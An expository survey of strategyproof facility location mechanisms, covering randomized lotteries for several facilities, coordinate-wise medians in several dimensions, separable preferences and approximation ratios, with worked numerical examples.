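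In the second profile, the best plan places a facility at each of the two large groups and none at the agent at 2, for a total distance of 1. A bad draw gives this agent a facility, which leaves one large group without one, and that group's members travel a total distance of m. Global Pair favours outlying agents and gives this one a facility with probability about 3/m, compared with about 2/m under Proportional.

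Ma and Peng measure the difference between such profiles by a number h, which they call dispersion. Let cᵢ be agent i's cost in the best plan and δ the distance between the plan's two facilities. Then

h = (sum of cᵢ × min{cᵢ/δ, 1}) / (sum of cᵢ).

This number is close to 0 in the first profile, where the only agent with a cost is very near a facility. It is 1 in the second, where the only agent with a cost is as far from its facility as the two facilities are from each other. Ma and Peng proved that the ratio is at most 4 − h/2 for Proportional and 3 + h for Global Pair. For the mixture, h cancels out:

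2/3 × (4 − h/2) + 1/3 × (3 + h) = 11/3 ≈ 3.667.

Different weights give a slightly lower ratio. An equal mixture would have a ratio of 3.5 on both profiles in the table, but Proportional does a little worse on the second profile if the group at 0 is about 2.7 times as large as the group at 1. Jia (2026) proved in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* that the best mixture on the line uses Proportional with probability about 0.519 and has a ratio of (74 + 4√3)/23, or about 3.519. A lower ratio requires something other than a fixed mixture of these two mechanisms.

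### What no lottery can achieve

Ma and Peng also raised the lower bound for lotteries from 1.045, where it had stood since 2009, to (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. Their proof uses two profiles with large blocks of agents at the same point.

1. There are 100 agents at 0, 59 at 1/2 and 100 at 1. The best plan builds at 0 and 1 and costs 59/2 = 29.5.
2. One of the agents at 1/2 reports −100 instead. For these reports, the best plan builds at −100 and 1/2 and costs 100.

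If a strategyproof lottery had a ratio of 1.2, its expected cost in the first profile would be at most 35.4. Let a be the expected distance from 1/2 to the nearest facility. Two of the points 0, 1/2 and 1 must have the same nearest facility, so the distances from the three points to their nearest facilities add up to at least 1/2. The expected distances for the 200 agents at 0 and 1 therefore add up to at least 100 × (1/2 − a), and those for the 59 agents in the middle add up to 59a. The total is at least 50 − 41a, which is 35.4 or less only if a is at least 0.356.

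The agent who reports −100 must not gain by this lie, so the expected distance from 1/2 to the nearest facility must also be at least 0.356 in the second profile. The expected distances of the other 58 agents at 1/2 then add up to at least 20.6. The distances of the agents at −100, 0 and 1 add up to at least 100 wherever the facilities are, so the expected total is at least 120.6. This is more than 1.2 times the smallest possible total, so no strategyproof lottery can have a ratio of 1.2.

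The bound approaches 1.207 as the blocks grow, if the middle block is about 0.586 times as large as each of the others. The older proof let a single isolated agent lie, so the incentive constraint limited only that agent's cost. In the newer proof, the constraint applies to everyone who shares the liar's true location, so it affects total cost much more. The best possible ratio for two facilities on a line is known only to lie between 1.207 and 3.519.

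### Lotteries for three facilities

Lu and colleagues found that the Proportional mechanism is no longer strategyproof when extended in the same way to a third facility. It fails because agents use the nearest facility. If a planner could make every agent whose reported location receives a facility use that facility, the extended mechanism would be strategyproof for any number k of facilities, with a ratio of at most 4k. This rule would be hard to impose on visitors to a public library, for example.

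In August 2026, two papers gave the first strategyproof lotteries for three facilities with a ratio that doesn't grow with the number of agents. Jia's Product-Gap mechanism assigns each set of three reports a weight equal to the product of the two gaps between neighbouring reports, and draws a set with probability proportional to its weight. With agents at 0, 1, 4 and 7, the calculation is:

| Facilities | Weight | Probability | Total cost |
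|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 7 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0, 4, 7 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.3 | 1 |

The expected cost is 1.6, while the lowest possible cost is 1. In general, the ratio of the two is at most 6. With two facilities, this mechanism is the same as Global Pair.

Aziz and colleagues use the same weights but first draw one agent at random, as in the Proportional mechanism, and then choose the other two reports. This lottery has a ratio of at most 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discovered the lottery and proved the results, which Aziz and colleagues then verified.

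Neither lottery is strategyproof for four or more facilities. In Jia's counterexample for Product-Gap, which has more than 10³⁰ agents, one agent reduces its expected cost by about 0.0003% by lying. This profile would never occur in practice, but a rule is strategyproof only if no agent can gain by lying in any profile.

### Maximum cost

For maximum cost, the two-extremes rule has a ratio of only 2, the best possible for a deterministic rule with three or more agents. No such rule can do better because, when one agent is very far from the others, one facility has to serve that agent and the rest face the one-facility problem, where the lower bound is 2.

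Procaccia and Tennenholtz found a lottery with a ratio of 5/3. It splits the range of the reports at its midpoint and measures how far the agents in each half are spread out. Let D be the larger of these two lengths. The best plan has a maximum cost of D/2. The lottery builds:

- at the two outermost reports with probability 1/2;
- at a distance D inwards from each of them with probability 1/6;
- at a distance D/2 inwards from each of them with probability 1/3.

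With peaks at 0, 4, 17 and 20, the agents in the left half span 4 and those in the right half span 3, so D is 4. The possible pairs are 0 and 20, 4 and 16, and 2 and 18. The maximum cost is 4 for the first two pairs and 2 for the third, which gives an expected maximum cost of 10/3. The lowest possible maximum cost is 2, so the ratio is 5/3.

The probabilities have to deter two kinds of lie. If the right half determines D, an agent on the left can report a point further left and shift all three possible left-hand sites by the same distance. The outermost site moves away from the agent, but the other two may move closer, so the outermost site needs at least as much probability as the other two together. An agent may also be able to increase D by d. This moves the innermost site away from the agent by d and may bring the middle site closer by d/2, so the innermost site needs at least half the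 probability of the middle one. Together, these conditions cap the probability of the middle site, which belongs to the best plan, at 1/3.

Adding a distant agent also extends the one-facility lower bound for lotteries to two facilities, so no strategyproof lottery for two facilities can have a ratio below 3/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz left open the gap between 3/2 and 5/3.

For three or more facilities, the theorem on deterministic rules also applies to maximum cost, so the ratio of anonymous deterministic rules goes from 2 to unbounded. *Strategyproof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions* (Fotakis and Tzamos, 2013) introduced a randomized rule, the Equal Cost mechanism, that keeps the ratio bounded for any number of facilities. It covers all the reports with separate intervals of equal length, one per facility, each at most twice as long as the lowest possible maximum cost. It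 then places a facility at random in each interval so that every point in the interval has the same expected cost.

When cost equals distance, each facility goes to either end of its interval with equal probability, as in the coin flip between the leftmost and rightmost reports. Every agent's expected distance is half the length of an interval, which is no more than the lowest possible maximum cost. No agent is ever more than one interval length from a facility, so the ratio for maximum cost is at most 2. The ratio for total cost is at most n, because each of the n agents has an expected cost no higher than the lowest possible maximum cost, which is no higher than the lowest possible total cost.

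## How can a problem in several dimensions be split into one-dimensional problems?

A site in a town has two coordinates, and an office may have to choose a humidity as well as a temperature. The simplest approach is to treat each coordinate as a separate problem on a line. The planner first fixes the axes, for example east–west and north–south, and then applies a strategyproof rule for the line to the reported values of each coordinate. The resulting numbers are the coordinates of the facility.

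If the planner uses the median for every coordinate, the result is the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three agents have peaks at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 5). The median of the first coordinates, 0, 4 and 1, is 1. The median of the second coordinates, 0, 1 and 5, is also 1, so the facility goes to (1, 1), which is not any agent's peak.

In a town with a grid of streets, people have to walk along the streets, so the distance from (x, y) to (u, v) is |u − x| + |v − y|, called the *Manhattan distance*. The facility at (1, 1) is 2, 3 and 4 away from the three agents, so the total distance is 9.

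With Manhattan distance, the coordinate-wise median keeps both advantages of the median on a line. An agent's cost is the sum of one part for each coordinate, and what the agent reports about a coordinate affects only that part. Because the median is strategyproof on a line, no false report can make any part smaller, so none can reduce the sum.

The total cost also separates into two parts:

(|u − x₁| + … + |u − xₙ|) + (|v − y₁| + … + |v − yₙ|).

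The planner can choose u to minimize the first bracket and v to minimize the second, and the median is the best choice for each. In the example, the brackets are then 4 and 5, so no site has a total cost below 9. The same argument works in any number of dimensions.

### Separable preferences

Splitting a decision is risky when what people want in one coordinate depends on the result in another. Suppose a town has to set its library's staff budget and its weekly opening hours. A resident who gets longer hours than she wanted may then want a larger budget too, so that the library isn't understaffed. Let u be the amount by which the budget exceeds her ideal, and v the amount by which the hours do, and suppose her cost is

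u² + v² − uv.

This cost is lowest at her peak, where u and v are both 0, and it falls along every straight line towards the peak. But if the others fix v at 2, the cost becomes u² − 2u + 4, which is lowest at u = 1.

She can therefore gain by lying under the coordinate-wise median. Suppose the other two residents report (−1, 2) and (3, 2), with all points measured from her ideal. If she reports honestly, the outcome is (0, 2) and her cost is 4. If she asks for a budget 1 higher than she wants, the outcome is (1, 2) and her cost is 3.

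Preferences are *separable* if how an agent ranks two options that differ in only one coordinate doesn't depend on the values of the other coordinates. The resident's preferences are not separable, because she prefers u = 0 to u = 1 when v is 0, but u = 1 to u = 0 when v is 2. Preferences based on Manhattan distance are separable, even if the agent gives some coordinates more weight than others.

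The split is still strategyproof under a condition somewhat weaker than separability. If a box has the agent's peak at one corner and some option at the opposite corner, the agent must like every point in the box at least as much as that option. For example, someone might find 21 °C best at any humidity, but prefer 20 to 22 when the air is humid and 22 to 20 when it is dry. These preferences are not separable, but they can satisfy the condition.

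This is enough because, under any of Moulin's rules for the line, an agent's option set is an interval, and an honest agent gets the point in it nearest to its peak. In each coordinate, the honest result is therefore between the peak and any result the agent could get by lying. So the honest outcome is inside the box between the agent's peak and the outcome of the lie, and the agent can't prefer the lie.

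Sometimes different axes solve the problem. The resident's cost equals

(u + v)²/4 + 3(u − v)²/4,

so it is separable in the sum and the difference of the two quantities. If everyone's cost has this form, the town can take the median of the sums and the median of the differences. In the example, the sums are 0, 1 and 5 and the differences are 0, −3 and 1, so the medians are 1 and 0. The outcome is (1/2, 1/2), and nobody can gain by lying.

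This remedy requires the same axes to suit every voter. In *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, Border and Jordan (1981) describe a voter's axes as that voter's perception of the issues, which may differ between voters. They proved that if voters can have any quadratic loss with small cross terms like −uv, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimous wishes are dictatorships.

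Splitting also requires every combination of results to be available. Suppose a town can spend at most 100 on three projects, and three residents propose (60, 40, 0), (0, 60, 40) and (40, 0, 60). The median for each project is 40, so the town would have to spend 120. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, studied sets of options that need not be boxes. They proved that the strategyproof rules are still generalized medians, but must also satisfy the intersection property, which keeps the outcome within the available options.

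### Must every strategyproof rule split?

The argument so far shows that deciding each coordinate separately can be strategyproof. For some kinds of preferences, there is no other way. Border and Jordan, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1983, first considered agents with costs of the form

a₁(x₁ − p₁)² + … + aₘ(xₘ − pₘ)²,

where p is the agent's peak and the weights a₁, …, aₘ are positive. Both the peak and the weights can differ between agents. A rule is *unanimous* if it chooses any point that is everyone's peak. Border and Jordan proved that a unanimous rule is strategyproof for these preferences if and only if it consists of a separate unanimous and strategyproof rule for each coordinate. The weights then have no effect on the outcome, even if the planner asks for them.

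Differences in weights force the split. Suppose an agent could bring the first coordinate of the outcome closer to the agent's peak by lying about its peak in the second. The lie might make the second coordinate worse, but an agent who cares little enough about that coordinate would still gain. Border and Jordan's proof uses such agents by making some of the weights arbitrarily small.

They then extended the theorem to all preferences that are both separable and *star-shaped*, meaning that outcomes improve along every straight line towards the peak. The rule can differ between coordinates. A town could use the median request for the library's opening hours and the highest request for its indoor temperature, or let one person decide the hours and another the temperature.

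The theorem needs unanimity. Storcken, Peters and colleagues (1997) found in *Strategy-proofness on Euclidean spaces* that strategyproofness alone does not force rules to split, even with separable quadratic preferences, but that adding either unanimity or Pareto efficiency does. For example, suppose one agent decides everything, but the first coordinate must be 0 or 1. If the agent's peak has a first coordinate of 1/2, the agent is indifferent between the two values, so the rule can choose 0 if the peak's second coordinate is negative and 1 otherwise. The agent always gets one of the best available options and has no reason to lie, yet the first coordinate of the outcome depends on the second coordinate of the report.

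*Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) proved a similar theorem for preferences that satisfy the box condition. If every option can win under some reports, a strategyproof rule must be a generalized median rule, which chooses each coordinate separately.

Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, studied how far these conditions on preferences can be relaxed when there are finitely many options. They identified a class of preference domains that can arise under a weaker form of separability. If preferences in such a domain are varied enough, every strategyproof rule on it splits. They also showed that any domain on which strategyproofness and splitting go together must belong to this class.

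### Straight-line distance

If agents care about straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the planner can use any perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between an agent and the facility is the sum of the squared differences in their coordinates on these axes. An agent can't reduce any of these differences by lying, so lying can't reduce the distance.

This guarantee covers only lies by a single agent. Suppose three agents have peaks at (0, 10), (10, 0) and (0, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which is 10 away from each of the first two agents' peaks. If those two agents both report (5, 5), the facility moves there and is about 7.1 away from each of their peaks. The coordinate-wise median is therefore not group strategyproof with Euclidean distance, unlike the median on a line.

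The choice of axes affects the outcome. With peaks at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 5), the medians of x and y put the facility at (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the medians of x + y and x − y are 5 and 0, which puts the facility at (2.5, 2.5). *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) cites work by Gershkov and colleagues showing that a well-chosen rotation can improve the result, judged by squared distances, for some likely distributions of peaks.

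The planner must fix the axes before seeing the reports, because otherwise an agent could gain by lying. Suppose the planner uses whichever of these two pairs of axes gives the lower total distance to the reported peaks. With honest reports, the original axes give (1, 1), with a total of 8.41, and the turned axes give (2.5, 2.5), with 8.57. The facility therefore goes to (1, 1), which is 4 away from the agent at (1, 5). If this agent reports (2.5, 2.5), the original axes give (2.5, 1), with a total of 5.69, and the turned axes give (2.5, 2.5), with 5.66. The facility then goes to (2.5, 2.5), which is 2.9 away from the agent's true peak.

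The axes also need to be perpendicular. If two roads meet at 120 degrees and the planner uses their directions as axes, the squared distance between two points is u² + v² − uv, where u and v are the differences in their coordinates. The library example has the same cost function, so agents can gain by lying in the same way.

Border and Jordan's theorem does not apply to Euclidean distance. Jia (2026) explains in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* that the theorem's domain includes agents who have the same peak but weight the coordinates differently. With Euclidean distance, an agent's peak determines its whole ranking, and no axes are special.

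Some strategyproof rules for Euclidean distance cannot be split into one-dimensional rules at all. Border and Jordan describe one for two agents in the plane. The first agent's report is the corner of a 45-degree wedge, and the rule chooses the point of the wedge closest to the second agent. Suppose the wedge covers the directions from north to north-east, the first agent is at (0, 0) and the second is at (4, 0). The closest point of the wedge is (2, 2). If the second agent moves to (6, 0), the outcome becomes (3, 3), so changing one coordinate of a report changes both coordinates of the outcome. Turning the axes by 45 degrees separates the coordinates when the outcome lies on the diagonal edge, but not when it lies on the vertical edge.

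Neither agent can gain by lying. The second already gets its favourite point in the wedge. With the second agent at (4, 0), the first can only reach points (x, y) where y ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 4, and (2, 2) is the closest of these to its peak.

For two agents, though, rules that can't be split by coordinate still partly resemble those that can. If a rule takes each coordinate from one of two agents, the outcome is a corner of the axis-parallel rectangle that has the agents at opposite corners. *Nearly Complete Characterization of 2-Agent Deterministic Strategyproof Mechanisms for Single Facility Location* (Lin, 2020) covers all unanimous strategyproof rules for two agents whose outcome moves with the agents when both move by the same amount in the same direction. It shows that the outcome of any such rule lies on the circle, or in higher dimensions the sphere, whose diameter joins the two agents.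 Every corner of the rectangle is on this circle, and so is the point (2, 2) in the wedge example.

### The plane with an odd number of agents

Requiring anonymity excludes the wedge rule, which treats the two agents differently. Goel and Hann-Caruthers list three theorems about anonymous strategyproof rules for an odd number of agents in the plane with Euclidean distance. In each, the rule must be a median in every coordinate for some pair of perpendicular axes, possibly with phantoms. The table gives the number of phantoms per coordinate for n agents, and the number for anonymous strategyproof rules on a line.

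| Additional condition | On a line | In the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| Unanimity | n − 1 | n − 1 |
| Pareto efficiency | n − 1 | 0 |

Kim and Roush proved the result for continuous rules in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984). Hans Peters, Hans van der Stel and Ton Storcken proved the other two, in 1993 and 1992. Their 1992 theorem means that a rule for an odd number of agents in the plane is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof if and only if it is the coordinate-wise median for some pair of perpendicular axes.

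On a line, n − 1 phantoms can't make the outcome inefficient. In the plane, Pareto efficiency requires the facility to be in or on the edge of the polygon spanned by the peaks. If all the phantoms are at the low end of both scales, the rule takes the smallest report in each coordinate. For peaks at (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 4), it would place the facility at (0, 0), although all three agents would prefer (1, 1).

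Without phantoms, the coordinate-wise median can't be outside the polygon when the number of agents is odd. Suppose there are 2k + 1 agents and their median m is outside. A straight line then separates m from all the agents. We can assume that the agents are on the upper right side of this line, since the other cases are mirror images. Every agent must then be to the right of m or above it, because an agent that is neither would be on the same side of the line as m. But at most k agents are to the right of m and at most k are above it, so at least one agent is neither.

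This count gives no contradiction when the number of agents is even or when there are three dimensions. Walsh notes that Peters and colleagues proved that no rule has all three properties in those cases.

*Generalized median solutions, strategy-proofness and strictly convex norms* (Peters, van der Stel and Storcken, 1993) extends the theorem to other ways of measuring distance, provided that the set of points within a given distance of a centre has no straight edges. The axes must then be perpendicular in a sense that depends on how distance is measured. The extension does not cover Manhattan distance, because the set is then a diamond.

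Nehring and Puppe proved in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules* that, with two coordinates and preferences that satisfy the box condition, the coordinate-wise median is again the only anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof rule. Here the axes are part of the problem, so the planner can't choose them.

Jia proved a theorem for Euclidean distance in any number of dimensions. It doesn't require Pareto efficiency, but assumes that the rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof, and that:

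- if all agents move by the same amount in the same direction, the facility moves with them;
- once the others have reported, no single agent can send the facility arbitrarily far away.

Every such rule uses one fixed set of perpendicular axes and chooses a fixed order statistic in each coordinate, such as the third smallest report. The first condition excludes phantoms at fixed landmarks, which would not move with the agents. The second excludes the smallest and largest reports, because one agent could move either of them as far as it liked. With three agents, this leaves only the median in each coordinate.

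### Percentile rules

Order statistics provide a general recipe for building coordinate-wise rules. Sui, Boutilier and Sandholm (2013), in *Analysis and Optimization of Multi-dimensional Percentile Mechanisms*, describe them by percentiles, so that the same description works for any number of agents. For each coordinate of each facility, the designer chooses a number p between 0 and 1. The rule sorts the n reported values of that coordinate and takes the one in position

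⌊(n − 1)p⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With one facility, p = 0 gives the smallest report, p = 1 the largest, and p = 1/2 the median.

Suppose 11 agents need two facilities in the plane. The designer chooses the percentiles (0.2, 0.7) for the first facility and (0.8, 0.3) for the second. The first facility is placed at the 3rd smallest first coordinate and the 8th smallest second coordinate, and the second facility at the 9th smallest and the 4th smallest. A facility's two coordinates may come from different agents, so the facility need not be at anyone's peak.

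Percentile rules are strategyproof for one facility by the box argument. The argument also works for several facilities, because the rule places each of them independently. An agent can't bring any facility closer by lying, so lying can't reduce the agent's distance to the nearest one.

This independence can also lead to very poor placements. If half of the agents are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), the percentiles (0, 1) and (1, 0) put the two facilities at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where nobody is. The percentiles (0, 0) and (1, 1) would put a facility at every peak here, but if the agents were at (0, 1) and (1, 0), they would put both facilities where nobody is.

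A designer who knows roughly where the agents are can choose better percentiles. Sui and colleagues drew sample profiles from a known distribution of preferences and looked for the percentiles that performed best on these samples. In their experiments, the resulting rules outperformed rules designed for the worst case. The rules remain strategyproof as long as the designer fixes the percentiles before the agents report.

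## What is lost when each dimension is decided separately?

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof because no agent can bring any coordinate closer to its peak by lying. But there can be another point that every agent prefers to the median. Suppose three agents have peaks at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In each coordinate, two agents report 0 and one reports 1, so the facility goes to (0, 0, 0), which is at distance 1 from every peak. With Euclidean distance, the point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.82 from each peak, so all three agents prefer it.

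The loss depends on how we measure distance. With Manhattan distance, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 away from each agent, while (0, 0, 0) is only 1 away, so all three prefer (0, 0, 0). If the coordinates are shares of a budget, each agent wants to spend everything on a different project, and taking the median for each project leaves the whole budget unspent.

The guarantees available on a line often fail when there are several dimensions, several facilities, or constraints on where facilities can go (Sui and Boutilier, *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*).

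### Three dimensions and even-sized groups

Choosing different axes does not solve the problem in three dimensions. Whichever perpendicular axes the planner fixes, the three agents' peaks could lie on separate axes, each one unit from the origin. All three agents would then prefer the centre of the triangle formed by their peaks to the chosen point.

A similar problem arises in the plane when the number of agents is even, because each coordinate then has two middle reports. Suppose half of the agents are at (1, 0) and half are at (0, 1). A rule that takes the smaller middle report in both coordinates places the facility at (0, 0), and one that takes the larger in both places it at (1, 1). Either way, every agent is 1 away from the facility, but would be 0.71 away if it were at (1/2, 1/2). A rule that takes the smaller first coordinate and the larger second coordinate places the facility at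 (0, 1), which is efficient here. But it also chooses (0, 1) when half of the agents are at (0, 0) and half are at (1, 1), and then everyone prefers (1/2, 1/2).

Peters and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof in either of these cases. The exception is when there is only one agent, since the rule can build at that agent's peak.

A lottery can avoid this impossibility. If the planner draws an agent at random and builds at the location that agent reports, the rule treats everyone alike and nobody gains by lying. The outcome is also Pareto efficient, because any other site would be worse for the agent drawn. With the three peaks above, each agent's expected distance is 2√2/3 ≈ 0.94, slightly less than under the coordinate-wise median.

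### A mistaken impossibility for Manhattan distance

The coordinate-wise median minimizes total Manhattan distance for any number of agents and dimensions. It is therefore also Pareto efficient, because a site that helped one agent and harmed none would have a lower total.

Walsh's paper on Euclidean and Manhattan space incorrectly claims, in Theorem 7 and the abstract, that no rule for Manhattan distance is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof with four or more agents in two or more dimensions. This contradicts the paper's own Theorem 8, which correctly gives the coordinate-wise median as a minimizer of total Manhattan distance.

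The error is in the last step of the proof. Walsh considers agents at (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and a rule that takes the smallest first coordinate and the second smallest second coordinate. This rule places the facility at (0, 0), although (1, 1) is closer to the agent at (2, 1) and no further from the others. Walsh then asserts that similar examples rule out every other choice of ranks. But with four agents, the second smallest report is a median. Taking it in both coordinates places the facility at (1, 0), where the total distance is 7, the lowest possible.

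The theorem also conflicts with Nehring and Puppe's result that the coordinate-wise median has all three properties for a wide class of preferences over two coordinates.

With three coordinates, efficiency requires the agents to agree on how much each coordinate matters. Suppose each of the three agents in the first example cares three times as much about the coordinate in which it reports 1 as about the other two. Each agent's cost is then 3 at (0, 0, 0) but 3 × 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 2.67 at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so all three prefer the second point, as they did with Euclidean distance.

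### How much total distance is lost?

The three agents' total Euclidean distance is 3 to (0, 0, 0) and √6 ≈ 2.45 to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the site that minimizes it, for a ratio of about 1.22.

If we drop the third coordinate, the peaks become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the median is still (0, 0). Suppose 50 agents are at (1, 0), 50 are at (0, 1) and one is at (0, 0). The total distance is 100 from the median but only about 71.4 from (1/2, 1/2), a ratio of about 1.40. As the two large groups grow, the ratio approaches √2, or about 1.414.

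No profile in the plane gives a higher ratio. The proof uses the fact that the Manhattan distance between two points in the plane is at least their Euclidean distance and at most √2 times as large. If m is the coordinate-wise median and g is the site with the lowest total Euclidean distance, then

Euclidean total at m ≤ Manhattan total at m ≤ Manhattan total at g ≤ √2 × Euclidean total at g.

The middle inequality holds because m minimizes the Manhattan total.

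For an odd number n of agents in the plane, Goel and Hann-Caruthers found that the total distance from the agents' peaks to the coordinate-wise median is at most √2 × √(n² + 1)/(n + 1) times the smallest possible total, and that this bound is exact. The ratio is about 1.12 for three agents and 1.30 for eleven. The worst case with three agents has peaks at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, whereas building at (0, 1) gives 2√5 ≈ 4.47.

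Goel and Hann-Caruthers also proved that no deterministic, anonymous, strategyproof rule has a lower ratio. Their proof uses the theorem that a unanimous rule of this kind must be a coordinate-wise median with n − 1 phantoms. Phantoms can improve the outcome on some profiles, but we can shift or mirror the worst-case profile so that they no longer help. The proof covers only anonymous rules, although later papers often describe √2 as the best ratio for any deterministic strategyproof rule.

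Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, proved that the ratio never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.547, in any number of dimensions. They also constructed profiles that approach this value as the number of dimensions grows. Several earlier papers had relied on an upper bound of √d, which follows from the comparison with Manhattan distance and left open the possibility that the loss grows without limit.

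If we extend the first example to d dimensions, with one agent one unit along each axis, we do not get such a profile, because the ratio is √(d/(d − 1)), which falls towards 1 as d grows. Gravin and Jia's worst cases combine agents who have large values in a few coordinates with a group that shares one peak.

An example of this kind with seven coordinates comes very close to the bound. Suppose there are 12 agents and the rule takes the sixth smallest report in each coordinate. Seven agents have peaks 3 units from the origin, each on a different axis, such as (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The other five share the peak (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). In each coordinate, six reports are 0 and six are positive, so the rule places the facility at the origin. The total distance is 7 × 3 + 5 × √7 ≈ 34.2. Building at the shared peak would reduce it to 7 × √10 ≈ 22.1, so the ratio is about 1.546.

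### Maximum distance

For maximum Euclidean distance, the coordinate-wise median has a ratio of 2 in the plane, the same as on a line. Walsh proved this for an odd number of agents by showing that the median is in or on the smallest circle that contains all the peaks. So no agent is further from the facility than the circle's diameter, and the best possible maximum distance is the circle's radius.

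This argument fails in three dimensions. Suppose two agents are at each of the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a seventh is at (1.8, 1.8, 1.8). The median is still (0, 0, 0), about 3.12 from the seventh agent, but (1, 1, 1) is within 1.42 of everyone, so the ratio is about 2.2. Always building at the same agent's peak would guarantee a ratio of at most 2 in any number of dimensions, because if every agent is within R of the best site, no two agents are more than 2R apart.

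Theorem 8 in Walsh's paper also gives a ratio of 2 for maximum Manhattan distance in any number of dimensions, but this is too low for three. If the seventh agent is at (3, 1, 1) instead, the median is 5 away from it, while (1, 1, 1) is at most 2 away from everyone. Walsh's proof treats each coordinate separately and adds up the results. The smallest possible maximum errors in the three coordinates are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2.5, but a single site can achieve a maximum distance of 2.

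### Why agents can manipulate the geometric median

The site with the lowest total Euclidean distance to the agents is called the *geometric median*. If a planner builds there, agents may gain by lying. Walsh gives an example with agents at (0, 0), (0, 2), (12, 0) and (12, 2). The geometric median is the centre of this rectangle, (6, 1), which is about 6.1 from the agent at (12, 0). If this agent reports (12, 2), the geometric median moves to (12, 2), which is 2 from the agent's true location.

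The geometric median places the facility as if every agent pulled it with equal strength towards the location they reported, however far away that location is. The pulls cancel out at the median, unless it is at an agent's report. On a line, an agent can pull only left or right, so exaggerating in the direction it already pulls changes nothing. The lie works in the plane because an agent can also change the direction of its pull by reporting a location off to one side. When two agents report (12, 2), their combined pull is strong enough to hold the facility there against the two agents on the left.

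Walsh used the same four agents to prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule, anonymous or not, can guarantee a ratio of 1.0003. This bound is much weaker than the √2 bound for anonymous rules, but it shows that some loss is unavoidable in the plane. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite a finding by El-Mhamdi and colleagues that the geometric median is approximately strategyproof when there are many agents, so lies may matter less in large groups.

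### Choosing the axes at random

A planner can reduce the expected loss in the plane by choosing the axes at random. With 50 agents at (1, 0), 50 at (0, 1) and one at (0, 0), turning the axes by 45 degrees moves the facility from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), which removes almost all of the loss. A fixed turn doesn't improve the worst case, because turning the agents' locations by the same angle would produce the same loss again.

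*Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) studies a rule that rotates the axes by a uniformly random angle and then takes the coordinate-wise median. Its approximation ratio for total distance is exactly 4/π, or about 1.273, compared with √2 for fixed axes. The rule is strategyproof for every angle, so an agent could not gain by lying even if it knew the angle drawn.

The proof again compares Euclidean and Manhattan distance. A segment of length 1 at an angle θ to one of the axes has Manhattan length |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This can be as large as √2, but its average over all angles is 4/π, which replaces √2 in the earlier chain of inequalities. The bound is tight for two large groups of equal size and one very distant agent, because the distant agent moves the median away from the best site at almost every angle.

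The planner has to pick one angle at random. Building at the average of the medians over all angles would give the same guarantee for total distance, but Barak shows that this rule, known as the projection median, is not strategyproof.

It is an open question whether any strategyproof lottery has a ratio below 4/π. Such a lottery would sometimes have to build at a location no agent reported. Suppose many agents are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their average distance is 1 from the centre and about 4/π from any point on the circle, so a lottery that only builds at reported locations can't do better than 4/π.

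Random axes help less in higher dimensions. Barak proved that the rule's ratio is at most 1.547 and at least √2 minus a term that shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

In the plane, the benefit of choosing the axes at random also depends on the objective. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) considers the family of costs with exponent p that Feigenbaum and colleagues studied on a line. With fixed axes, the coordinate-wise median has an approximation ratio of √2 for every p from 1 to 2. With random axes, the ratio rises from 1.273 at p = 1 to about 1.353 at p = 1.5 and √2 at p = 2, where randomization no longer helps.

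A prediction of the best site can also reduce the loss. Agrawal and colleagues proposed adding cn copies of the predicted site to the n reports before taking the coordinate-wise median. With c = 0.1, the ratio in the plane is at most 1.29 if the prediction is correct and 1.58 if it is arbitrarily wrong. Barak showed that random axes improve these guarantees to 1.27 and 1.56. With c = 0.5, the guarantees are 1.05 and 3.16, and Barak's bounds for random axes improve neither.

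### Two facilities in the plane

The two-extremes rule has a bounded ratio for both total and maximum distance on a line, but in the plane no percentile rule for two facilities has a bounded ratio for either measure. Sui, Boutilier and Sandholm proved the planar result for total distance, and Walsh extended it to maximum distance.

When the agents occupy only two points, a rule with a bounded ratio must build at both. Three profiles show that no percentile rule can always do so:

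1. All agents but one are at (0, 0), and the last is at (1, 1). One facility must be at (1, 1), so it must take the largest report in both coordinates.
2. One agent is at (0, 0), and all the others are at (1, 1). The other facility must be at (0, 0), so it must take the smallest report in both coordinates.
3. The agents are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). As noted earlier, a rule that satisfies the first two requirements then builds where nobody is.

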